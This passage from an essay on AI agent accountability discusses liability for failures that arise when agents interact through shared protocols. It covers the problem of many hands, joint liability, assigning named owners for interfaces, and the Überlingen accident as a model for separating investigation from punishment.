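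The exemption is reasonable because people who give away a protocol would probably stop if they had to pay for every failure that involved it, and they don't control how companies use it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified the drawback in 1996, when she listed "ownership without liability" among the barriers to accountability in computing. She was writing mainly about companies that sold software while disclaiming responsibility for it, but the concern also applies here, because the interfaces shared by the most agents carry the fewest legal duties.

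Maintainers could take on modest duties without promising to pay anyone. They could name a person responsible for each part of a protocol, publish known gaps and commit to answering defect reports within a set time. This would add work for projects that depend partly on volunteers, so the companies that profit from the protocols would have to help fund it.

### The problem of many hands

Attributing a failure to an interface could leave no one responsible. Each team would point out that its own agent worked, and a careless company could blame almost any failure on an interaction. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. He argued that so many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for any of them.

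The objection is partly right. When many reasonable actions combine to cause a harm, there may be no decisive contributor for a victim to sue, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge. But blaming an agent or a person who did nothing wrong wouldn't solve this and would leave the interface unrepaired. There are better ways to prevent people from avoiding responsibility.

One is joint liability, as in the heating example. The owner of the flat can recover the full €8,000 without working out how much each company contributed. The companies still have the difficult task of settling their shares among themselves, but the owner no longer has to wait for that. If one of two liable companies is bankrupt, the other may have to pay everything, even if it contributed little. Companies may therefore charge more or refuse to connect their agents to those of small suppliers. The directive lets small software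 suppliers agree with a manufacturer that it won't recover its costs from them, which eases this problem somewhat.

Assigning duties in advance makes individual responsibility possible again. If the head of payments owns the cap, an investigator can ask whether that person knew about the breaches, had the authority to stop them and acted within a reasonable time. Failing to repair a known fault is an individual failure, even if the original harm didn't result from one. This works only for interfaces on the list, and keeping the list up to date takes time. It can also produce a scapegoat if the company gives someone the title but not the authority.

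Organisations can also separate diagnosis from punishment, as ICAO's rules for accident investigations require. After Überlingen, the BFU explained the accident and recommended repairs, while courts decided criminal guilt and compensation. In 2006, a German court held Germany liable to the Russian airline for the mistakes of the Swiss air traffic control company, because Germany had never validly handed over control of its airspace. Germany appealed. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four of the company's managers. Different parties therefore had to make repairs, pay compensation and answer for the deaths, and describing the gap in the rules did not prevent the convictions.

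Separate proceedings are slow and expensive, and they can conflict. People speak more openly to investigators who aren't trying to punish them, but victims may need the same evidence to prove a claim. Aviation rules restrict the use of some investigation records, such as witness statements, for other purposes. Companies that run AI agents generally have no equivalent protection. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court may order a company to give a claimant its frank report on how its agents jointly caused a harm. This helps the claimant, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to advise against writing such a report.
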